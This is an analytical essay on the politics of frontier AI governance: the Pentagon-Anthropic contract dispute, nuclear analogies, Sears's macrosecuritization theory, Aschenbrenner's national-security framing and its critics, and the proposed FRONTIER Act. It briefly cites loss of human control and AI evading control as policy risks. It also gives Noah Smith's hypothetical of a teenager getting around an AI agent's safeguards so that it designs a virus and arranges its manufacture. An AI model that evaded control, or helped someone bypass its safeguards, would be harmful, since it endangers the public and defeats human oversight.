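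According to Gizmodo, Luckey defended the government's power over companies by citing Truman's executive order taking over the railroads. The example supports the power of Congress more than that of presidents, because Truman seized the railroads under powers Congress had granted. When he seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 without such a law, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

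The Biden administration agreed to Anthropic's limits in 2024, and the Trump administration agreed to them again in 2025, so it is also odd to describe the contract as a company overruling voters. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to back AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is weak evidence against Luckey, who thinks the public governs through elections and laws. Ball gave a stronger reply on EconTalk, where he said that he struggled to trust an unfettered executive with AI, given the state of the republic, and that corporations at least lack a monopoly on legitimate violence.

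So Luckey's argument is a good reason to obey statutes and pass more of them, but a much weaker reason to obey a secretary who sets a deadline on a question Congress has never settled.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Torenberg's firm, wrote on Twitter that everyone who had wanted government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin, who has called for more oversight for years, was one of the people Andreessen had in mind, and he replied with the example of a fire chief. A citizen can support a law that lets the chief close streets for safety and still object when he closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through. Policies differ in how much control they give the state, but also in which powers officials have, what they use them for, and whether anyone can appeal.

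The reply works, but the charge of hypocrisy does fit people who support oversight only while they agree with the overseers. Wiblin admits that a process he favours may produce results he dislikes, as when a city has the right to decide on zoning and its mayor blocks all new housing. He sees nothing hypocritical in weighing the process against its results. Still, supporters of oversight are more convincing if they state its limits before they know who will hold the power.

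Amodei's June proposal does this. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block a release only on those grounds, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those powers would not have let anyone punish a company for its views on surveillance.

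### Cancelling a contract and punishing a company

Ball concedes much of the government's case. In an essay that Noahpinion quotes at length, he writes that Anthropic used a contract to impose what felt like public policy, and that the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms. On EconTalk he added that if the limits mattered so much, Anthropic should have refused in 2024 to sell anything until Congress wrote them into law. But he questions whether "all lawful use" is a normal request. A missile contract contains no such clause, and governments routinely buy software with restrictions.

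Ball's main objection is that the department then told every company in America to do business on its terms or lose its business. It could have cancelled the contract, said publicly that such limits were unacceptable, and bought from someone else. According to TBPN Digest's *government threatening Anthropic's existence over a contract dispute* (2026), an interview summary that mistakenly blames the Biden administration for the threat, Ball could defend a rule that kept any product with such restrictions out of federal contracts, but not a penalty aimed at a whole company.

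Ball thinks even the narrower designation could do lasting damage. He asks whether Microsoft would be as large as it is today if the Pentagon had kept its contractors from using Windows on military work in the early 1990s. He also expects the designation to hurt American technology companies abroad, where buyers trust them partly because they don't see them as arms of the state, as they do Chinese companies. Ball made these arguments in March, when he was a fellow at a think tank. He has since joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

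Smith answers that this is not a matter of law, norms or private property. If AI is a superweapon, cancelling the contract leaves it in private hands, but so would meeting the Pentagon's demand. A company that accepts an "all lawful uses" clause still has its model and can train a better one next year. Smith's argument therefore supports rules about who may possess such systems, applied to every lab, rather than action against only the lab that refused the clause.

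Ball would have the government supervise AI companies roughly as it supervises banks, where regulators oversee the institution without approving each loan. In an emergency, he would use the Defense Production Act to give the government priority access to computing power, while leaving the companies in private ownership.

### A few stewards or many

Thompson doesn't trust Amodei as a steward, but he doesn't want a small group of approved labs either. He thinks that if all powerful AI were closed, its owners would have unimaginable power, and that the incentives to build competing models are too strong for anyone to keep the number small. Since he expects AI to be the best defence against AI, he concludes that open models make the world safer.

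Thompson reasons the same way about Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. If AI is as decisive as Amodei believes and China can't have it, China's best move might be to destroy the factories so that nobody can. Thompson would therefore sell China chips, though he admits that China would probably get autonomous weapons sooner as a result.

This is hard to reconcile with his first premise. Publishing a model that is like a nuclear weapon would arm everyone on Earth, and a model that protects people best when everyone has it isn't much like a nuclear weapon. He can still argue that restriction won't work, but that is a claim about what is feasible, and a world where nobody can restrict such a weapon might be very dangerous.

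Smith draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines Eric, an angry teenager who gets around an AI agent's safeguards and has it design a deadly virus with a long incubation period. The agent finds a laboratory to make the virus and post him a sample. Smith calls the case extreme, and someone at the laboratory could stop Eric. But there is a gap in Thompson's reasoning, because a defender's AI is not much use if the virus spreads for weeks before anyone notices it. Amodei also thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology, more so than in hacking.

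Thompson's claim looks better in software, where defenders can use the same tools as criminals to find flaws and then fix them, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But wide distribution protects people only if defenders use the tools, and many victims of the autumn 2026 attacks had left known flaws unfixed. It seems reasonable to be fairly relaxed about open models for coding and much stricter about those for biology.

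### Without the bomb

Thompson himself mentions two differences between AI and nuclear weapons on The a16z Show. First, countries can track uranium and find enrichment plants, whereas a model's weights are files that people can copy. Second, the US government paid for the first atomic bombs, but AI costs so much that labs must sell to everyone. Thompson compares this to Intel's early days, when co-founder Bob Noyce sold chips to the government but refused to design them for it, because the much larger consumer market would pay for faster progress. A state that took over the labs would have to replace the revenue from that market, or its models would fall behind.

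Others object to the comparison altogether. The technology writer M.G. Siegler asks what good a nuclear bomb can do, noting that even people who fear AI expect it to have benefits. Ball calls the analogy "quite poor", partly because he expects ordinary people to learn and express themselves through AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

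Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons when he discusses competition between countries. When he turns to regulation in the same essay, he says the best analogy for now is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies make them badly. The argument for state control depends heavily on which analogy is right.

| Claim | If AI is like a nuclear weapon | If AI is like an airliner |
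|---|---|---|
| The government may refuse a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere | Holds | Holds |
| Elected lawmakers should set the limits on military use | Holds | Holds |
| The government may test models and block dangerous ones | Holds, but is probably not enough | Holds, since regulators ground unsafe aircraft |
| No private company may own a frontier model | Follows from the monopoly on force | Fails, since private companies own airliners |
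| The government may break a company that refuses its terms | Fails, because rules on possession would do the job | Fails |

The first two claims are Thompson and Luckey's strongest, and they do not rely on an analogy. The fourth depends entirely on how powerful the models become. Amodei thinks the most capable ones may become similar to weaponizable nuclear material, perhaps fairly soon, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures than he now proposes. At that point Smith could take his first premise from Amodei, and his argument would be much harder to reject.

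## The argument that national security framing makes AI more dangerous

Thompson, Smith and Luckey all ask which American institution should control AI. Other critics think the question itself adds to the danger. They argue that officials who treat AI as a matter of national survival will rush to build it before a rival does and lose interest in agreements that could protect everyone.

The critics' main source is Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who asked why states so rarely act together against dangers to all of humanity. He defended his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023).

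### Ten threats to humanity

Sears looked for cases in which a credible speaker said that something threatened humanity's survival and proposed extraordinary action against it. He called it "macrosecuritization failure" when states then did too little to remove or reduce the danger.

Sears starts from the lack of any world authority that could speak or act for humanity, which leaves the decision to the great powers. According to his dissertation's abstract, which the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces, two ways of describing the danger compete for their leaders' attention. One puts humanity's survival first and tends to favour mutual restraint, while the other puts the nation's survival first and tends to favour strength. Sears found that great powers can reach agreement when the first prevails. When the second prevails, leaders fear their rival more than the danger itself,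 macrosecuritization fails, and the powers fall back on rivalry. He thought the result depended on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence and interest domestic groups have in the outcome, and what leaders believe about the threat.

Gideon Futerman's essay *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) applies this theory to AI. It lists ten cases from the dissertation and treats four as at least partial successes.

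| At least partly successful | Failed |
|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear winter | Global warming |
| Ozone hole | Climate emergency |
| | Biodiversity loss |
| | Artificial intelligence |

Ten cases is a small sample, and they overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The sorting is also debatable. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, suggests in *Nathan Sears* (2023) that Sears should have counted the control of anti-ballistic missiles as an example of great power cooperation. So we can't tell from the list how often national framing defeats the alternative. The theory depends more on the three cases Sears studied closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

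### The attempt to control the bomb

The American bomb programme grew out of a national security warning by scientists. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs. By 1942 the US Army was running the programme under General Leslie Groves, and Szilard was working for people who distrusted him.

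Some of the scientists soon wanted restraint. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to seek an agreement on controls with the Soviet Union before either side had the bomb. The two leaders rejected the idea and agreed that Bohr must be kept from leaking anything to the Russians. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard then collected signatures on a petition to President Truman, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

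Bohr, Franck and Szilard took up humanity's cause during the Manhattan Project, while they still had access, but secrecy let them argue only with officials whose job was to win the war. Their efforts contradict Futerman's claim that the physicists took up the cause only after the project, when they had lost much of their access.

After the war, governments came to support international control of atomic energy. The United States, Britain and Canada jointly called for it in November 1945, and in March 1946 a panel under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main technical thinker, published a plan. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and all the plants that could make bomb material, and nations would run only harmless plants. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

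Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who added punishments that no country could veto. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under his proposal the United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the risk during the transition. In July, during the talks, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

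The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. It and the United States went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, with a combined explosive power that Global Governance Forum (2024) puts at several tonnes of TNT for every person on the planet.

In the United States, the scientists won one fight after the war, when Congress gave the programme to a civilian commission instead of the army. But the same law imposed strict secrecy, even towards Britain. In 1949 a committee of advisers under Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, another physicist, campaigned for it, and Truman went ahead. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing at which Teller testified against him, which shows that people who advise a secret programme from inside can lose their influence if they lose their clearance.

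This history fits Sears's account well, but it is unclear whether a different framing could have won. Baruch's speech described the danger as one to all humanity, and it changed little. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the journal article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), describes Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control and adds that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If that is right, better American arguments would probably not have been enough. The summary also describes a timing problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time most of them agreed, governments had built their defences around it and found it hard to remove.

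*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) puts more weight on the system of sovereign states than on anyone's choice of words. On this view, a demand that states give up power to save humanity is an attack on the system they belong to, and officials respond by coming to see the danger as something humanity can live with indefinitely. The article finds the same response in the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. If this explanation is better, framing matters less than Sears thought, because the state system would push leaders towards a national security framing anyway.

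### Biological weapons and the ozone layer

Things went better with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up their programmes for national security reasons and negotiated the treaty afterwards. The United States wanted to keep the technology from spreading to its adversaries. It already had nuclear weapons, so it had little use for a cheap, unpredictable weapon that poorer countries could copy.

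Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention succeeded, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty has no inspectors, so other governments could not reliably detect the programme. Still, few governments now openly defend such weapons. Hoover Institution (2025) credits this partly to a norm that treats anyone who uses them as an enemy of all mankind, and warns that the norm will fail if nobody renews it. So the appeal to national interest seems to have helped get the treaty signed, and the appeal to humanity seems to have helped make the weapons shameful.

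Protecting the ozone layer was a clearer success. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Chemical firms could develop substitutes, and no army gained anything by keeping the old chemicals.

In both cases the great powers gave up something of modest value to them, whereas the atomic bomb looked like the most valuable weapon in the world. This suggests a rival explanation for Sears's pattern. Leaders may put humanity's security first when they would give up little by doing so, and talk about the nation's survival when the technology is valuable. AI looks more like the bomb in this respect, so Sears's pessimism about it is reasonable on either explanation.

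### Aschenbrenner and his critic

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the fullest argument for treating AI as a national security matter. He expected companies to build superintelligence by about 2030 and the US government to take over the work in a programme he called "The Project". His closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, sets out a position he named "AGI Realism". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The position's three tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and "the most powerful weapon mankind has ever built"; that America must lead, because liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping got superintelligence first; and that "we need to not screw it up", since people might use the technology to destroy one another or fail to control it. He calls these dangers manageable and dismisses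 indefinite pauses as "clearly not the way".

Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, and three refer to a race with China. The counts illustrate the essay's emphasis but are weak evidence on their own, since an essay about government policy would mention national security often whatever its author feared. Futerman's better evidence is a passage in which Aschenbrenner says the scenario that worries him most is the theft of a model that can do AI research, by China or another adversary, just before AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

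Futerman argues that national security framing helps create the conditions it describes. A government that believes its survival depends on being first will race even if nobody else is racing. American officials feared a "missile gap" in the late 1950s although the United States was ahead, and the Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb. A secret programme would also push safety researchers aside, as the atomic programme did. States that saw AI as the key to survival would not trust one another enough for a joint project or a pause.

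He also expects the race to raise the risk of war. Nuclear powers have avoided fighting one another partly because each can retaliate. If one of them were about to build something that made retaliation impossible, the others might attack first. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a state that controlled superintelligence would permanently undermine China's security, so a Chinese leader might consider a preemptive strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that humanity could lose control of AI in an arms race.

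National security framing can affect ordinary lawmaking well before anyone builds a superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". A legislator who proposes a testing rule then has to defend herself against the charge that she is helping China.

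Futerman does not think any of this is inevitable. Expert communities helped persuade people to treat the ozone hole, nuclear winter and, to a lesser degree, climate change as threats to humanity, although the atomic scientists failed to do the same for nuclear weapons. He thinks the people who work on AI safety are better placed than most of those groups because they have money, some hold influential posts, and a moratorium on advanced AI would directly affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels. He blames Aschenbrenner for using that influence to promote the national security framing. Aschenbrenner compares his circle to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. Futerman finds this revealing because Szilard and Oppenheimer spent years trying to restrain the weapons they had helped to build, while Teller kept pushing for more powerful ones.

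### When the model is the danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind often frame AI differently from Aschenbrenner. The 2023 statement on extinction risk names AI as the danger and humanity as the thing to protect. Futerman expects national security framing to speed up AI development unless people see AI itself as the threat, because defeating a rival would not remove that threat. He adds that lab leaders who have warned of extinction will find it harder than the oil industry did to claim later that their product is harmless.

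That makes the labs' statements better than *Situational Awareness* by his standard, though perhaps not by much. The atomic scientists also said the weapon itself was the danger, and Baruch publicly agreed in 1946, but the US government still meant to keep its bombs until controls on everyone else were working. A warning about a technology doesn't settle who should be kept from having it, and governments tend to decide that other countries should. Amodei's January essay and the Glasswing announcement both begin with a danger to everyone, then argue that democracies must stay ahead.

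The state's choice of whom to restrict also matters. Lutnick's licence requirement in June was based on nationality, so it did not cover American criminals. The officials who wrote it feared what the models could do, but they treated foreigners' access to them as the danger.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests another reason to be careful with security claims. People who use a model every day know what it gets wrong, so they resist abstract claims about its power. People without that experience resist security claims less, and a state that moved advanced AI into classified programmes would leave the public without it. A lab that withholds a model, even for good reasons, has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Between April and June 2026, most people who heard that Mythos was dangerous could not try it and had to rely on Anthropic, its partners and a few official testers.

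### Lower standards for military AI

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the more practical objection that talk of an arms race and of human extinction has let AI companies substitute their own weaker standards for the safety standards that engineers apply to weapons and power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

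The argument relies on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, and helped found the field of risk analysis. Starr distinguished a society's *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk it will bear, from a *risk threshold*, the level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. He thought experts should measure the risk and leave elected representatives and regulators to decide how much is acceptable. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision for a society.

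Starr held these views during a real arms race. He had helped build the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and supported its use. So Khlaaf and Myers West ask why a supposed race with China should excuse AI companies from standards that a nuclear engineer accepted during the race with the Soviet Union.

Proponents of this argument describe a shift they call "safety revisionism". In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings beyond an agreed limit. AI companies often use the word to mean that a model follows its developer's intentions. They have borrowed terms such as "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use) without the agreed limit that the system must be shown to meet. A military that trusts these terms may deploy a system that would fail the older tests. Enemies could then exploit its weaknesses,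 so rushing to deploy AI would leave the United States worse off against China. Since military standards often influence civilian ones, the looser rules could also spread to hospitals and power grids.

The part about the arms race has held up well. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude, including autonomous weapons, for which Anthropic said it was not reliable enough. The part about extinction is weaker, because Anthropic's belief in catastrophic risk did not stop it from defending the kind of reliability limit that Khlaaf and Myers West want. They also wrote in April 2025 that AI is not itself a weapon but a tool for decisions and automation, and that description fits less well when a model can take over a computer network by itself. Their strongest point still holds, because no elected body has yet said how often a military AI system may fail, and that gap becomes more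 serious as systems become more capable.

### Is failure built into the definition?

Some readers of Futerman's essay thought his central argument was circular. He had written that national framing is dangerous "definitionally" if it leads to macrosecuritization failure, because Sears defines such failure as an inadequate response to the danger. One reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition.

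Futerman conceded that he had put it badly. The definition establishes only that failure is bad. Whether national framing causes failure is a historical question, which he thinks the case studies answer. He also admitted that the definition is imprecise, because governments might deal with a danger effectively without accepting that it threatened all humanity.

The concession matters because biological weapons may be such a case. Nixon did not need to believe that anthrax could end the species to renounce them. Recording separately what leaders said the danger was, what measures they took, and how much danger remained afterwards would help researchers find cases where national framing was followed by a safer world. A study that looks only for appeals to humanity could miss them. Causation could also run the other way. A leader who has already decided to build a weapon will talk about national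 survival to justify it, so the words would accompany the failure without causing it.

### Incentives and treaties

Stephen Clare replied on the same forum that he thought Futerman had mistaken a choice between incentives for a choice between stories. In a passage that Futerman admits he had missed, Aschenbrenner considers a treaty and calls it "fanciful". Governments worried enough about AI to sign one would also know that a country that fell months behind might never catch up, so each would be tempted to break out of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this, which is that states with no authority above them compete to protect themselves, even if none wants to dominate.

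Clare also objected that Aschenbrenner sees the nation as a means to an end. Aschenbrenner writes that he supports freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and wants a world where different ones can flourish. Futerman answers that if a race is dangerous, it is equally dangerous when people run it for humanity's sake.

Futerman argues that predicting states will break out of a treaty assumes they always seek more power. States that mainly want to be secure might prefer a stable balance. He also sees a hopeful contrast with the 1940s. The Baruch Plan failed partly because one side already had the bomb and the other would not accept limits until the first gave it up. Nobody has a superintelligence, so no country would have to disarm first. That seems right, but the advantage shrinks as ordinary frontier models become useful for attack, because countries would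 then be bargaining over abilities that one of them already had.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think countries' incentives would change if they understood the danger. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case using the example of North Korea, which built nuclear weapons illegally but has not used them, since nobody would win a nuclear war.

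North Korea has refrained from using nuclear weapons, but it did build them, and with superintelligence the building is supposed to be the fatal step. The book compares AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top rung kills everyone and nobody knows where it is. A government might accept all of this and still think that one more rung was safe, so a treaty would need to say where to stop before anyone could prove that the next step was fatal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) tries to widen support for stopping early by arguing that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical upheaval. Governments could then back it without being convinced that AI would escape control.

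Clare's remaining challenge, the hardest to answer, is that showing national framing to be the wrong choice requires comparing it with an attempt at cooperation that might collapse. Such an attempt has its own dangers, including the spread of the technology and a lasting authoritarian regime. Neither Futerman nor Aschenbrenner makes that comparison in any detail. Futerman gives good reason to doubt that America must race, but doesn't show that a pause would work.

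Claiming to speak for humanity also carries risks. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether a policy built around Sears's ideas would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Sears had similar doubts, and Belfield quotes him asking who defines "humanity" and for what ends, and admitting that his own work glossed over differences between communities. Emergency powers can be dangerous even when they are meant to protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the extreme example of a government that builds mass surveillance to stop anyone anywhere from developing a technology that could destroy civilisation.

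### Telling the helpful form from the harmful one

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the consequences depend less on whom a government wants to protect than on what it fears and how it responds. They argue that pursuing national security helps global security when states fear the same thing and harms it when states fear one another. If the United States requires AI developers to block help with pathogens, or tightens checks on orders for synthetic DNA, it acts for its own citizens but also protects everyone else, because diseases cross borders. When states fear one another, each puts more money into the AI race, takes less care, and has less reason to sign international agreements.

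Some measures meant to keep America ahead of China can also make AI safer. The US government might force American labs to guard their models' weights purely to stop China from copying them, but this would also make the weights harder for terrorists to steal and slow the spread of dangerous models.

A simple way to sort such measures is to ask whether the country would be safer if its rival did the same.

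| Measure | What its authors fear | If the rival did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Someone making a pathogen | Both would be safer |
| Stronger protection of model weights | Theft by a rival or by criminals | Both would be safer from third parties |
| A crash programme to build superintelligence first | The rival getting there first | Both would be in more danger |
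| A licence for foreigners to use a powerful hacking model | Attacks from abroad | Each would be safer from the other's model, but its allies' defenders would lose a tool |

June's licence requirement does better on this test than its critics might expect. Americans would have been safer if the Chinese government had kept Kimi K3's weights from being published. But the requirement didn't restrict Americans who wanted to misuse the models or limit the development of stronger ones, as it would have if the government had feared the models themselves.

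Chip controls are harder to classify because putting China behind could either start a race or give the leader time to be careful. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both hope for the second, and Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of a year or two would allow an extra six months for safety research at the critical moment. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. When its scientists learned that Germany had no bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and the rest carried on. A government that wants a lead for safety could make that claim testable by committing now to how much of the lead it would give up and which test results would require it to slow down.

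## The argument for handling AI danger as a managed risk under ordinary law

A person can believe what the labs say about hacking and pathogens and still object to secret thresholds and confidential letters. Airliners, medicines and nuclear power stations can all kill many people, and governments control them mostly through published statutes, inspectors and courts. On this view, AI is dangerous enough to need the same controls, and emergency measures are a poor substitute for them.

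### Rules that need no emergency

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that many proposed AI rules don't require securitization. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they trained them and how the models performed in tests. Drug companies and aircraft makers routinely report similar information. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments would probably need to securitize AI only before doing something much more intrusive, such as registering, monitoring and controlling every system above a certain capability.

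Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore recommend managing AI as a long-term risk. Officials could then act without first having to show that anyone's survival is at stake. They could weigh social and economic effects alongside security, and in time AI might become an ordinary subject of policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells admit that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent and lead people to police their own behaviour, and that the approach depends on rival governments trusting one another.

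Drug regulation suggests that ordinary law can go further than some people assume. Companies need government approval to sell a new drug in the United States, a system Congress built through statutes in 1938 and 1962. Each statute followed a drug disaster, though, so legislators may need a shock before they act.

Congress had passed no reporting law for AI, so Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute for mobilising industry. Because the reporting requirement depended on an executive order, President Trump could end it by revoking the order on his first day back in office.

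### Published terms for access

Much of the 2026 emergency concerned who may use a model, when, and on what terms. In RUSI's June essay, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that frontier models deserve some attention from security officials, and she sees good reasons to give vetted experts more access than the public. She objects that nobody outside can see the terms. She distinguishes governments, which want to examine a model before it spreads, from outside evaluators, who test its safety, and defenders, who use it to repair software. She asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it.

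European law addresses some of this for governments. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, officials can demand information and documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the EU AI Office can evaluate the model itself and bring in independent experts. Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and set a deadline. Trump's June order relies instead on a classified threshold, so customers and allied governments cannot see what brings a model under review.

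The EU and American thresholds also measure different things. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Publishing that threshold doesn't help attackers, but training compute is only a rough measure of danger. The American threshold concerns hacking ability, which is a better guide to the danger, but it is harder to publish safely. Publication hasn't settled everything in Europe, either. The Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it, and Hurel reports that labs are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it regulates them.

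She would apply principles that information security has used for decades, giving people the least access their task requires, for a limited time, and showing them only the data they need. She asks whether the 30 days in Trump's order are the minimum needed to review a model's hacking ability or just the period that could be negotiated. She also objects that "trusted partner" is a political designation that doesn't specify how much access someone gets. A proper access level would specify, for instance, whether a tester may use the model without its safeguards.

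Common standards could also help the labs. Each lab now bargains with Washington alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk cannot easily refuse a "voluntary" request. With an agreed standard, the company could at least show when officials were asking for more than the standard allowed.

### Spreading the power

Leicht dislikes secret rules as much as Hurel does, but he thinks securitization will go ahead whatever anyone argues. Like Noah Smith, he expects states to defend their monopoly on force. He thinks AI is easier to control than the printing press was because it depends on centralized infrastructure and huge investments. He also expects officials to keep asking companies questions such as whether someone could bypass a model's safeguards or copy the model through its answers. The honest answer is usually that this is unlikely or would take time, and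 Leicht doubts an intelligence official will accept it.

He expects controls to accumulate in steps. An agency overreaches, critics force it to withdraw some of its controls, and the rest stay. The June export controls fit this pattern, since Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement but Anthropic's promises about future models remained. The supply chain dispute fits less well, because a court threw out one of the two designations completely.

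Since Leicht doesn't think anyone can stop the process, he wants to divide the power it creates:

- **Civilian agencies** should stay involved, because once information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide.
- **Congress** should pass a law soon. He warns that legislators who wait for a crisis often hand the executive more power, as they did with the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001.
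- **Independent evaluators** should grow faster than the state's own testing capacity, so that officials cannot claim to be the only experts. He finds this realistic partly because many officials would rather not have the job.

He would also protect whistleblowers, and he likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence after a crash but cannot regulate airlines. He admits that all this would only "take some of the edge off".

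His forecast may underrate ordinary regulators. Aviation authorities routinely accept probabilistic answers. They certify an airliner when its maker shows that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours. If intelligence officials can't work with probabilities, that is a good reason to give the job to regulators who can.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill Leicht wants passed, would impose more duties on larger developers. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to by helping someone make a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack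 or serious crime, or evading control.

| Developer | Who counts | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; regularly report risks from models used internally |
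| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, who would have to show they were independent of the AI industry. The companies would still choose which verifier to hire.

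"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People make this kind of trade-off in ordinary politics, and it partly answers the complaint that no elected body has said how much danger is acceptable. But Congress would only set the test. Verifiers supervised by Commerce would apply it, and a very useful model could pass with a risk that would make a less useful one fail.

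The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The bill therefore wouldn't settle the dispute over using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it offers little protection from the danger Amodei sees in a government's use of AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill would give whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could probably use the confidential channel open to the public, but that channel takes reports of incidents, and a company can commit a violation without causing an incident. The paper's other objection is that the bill would override state safeguards. According to BillTrack50, it would displace state laws that put new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, while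 leaving consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, defends uniform standards as better than a patchwork of fifty state standards.

State law has been an issue for the proposal from the start. In June LawAI, a legal research institute, reviewed an earlier draft and called it the first serious attempt to do lawfully and openly what the Fable episode had shown to be necessary. But LawAI advised Congress not to pass that draft, and wanted narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

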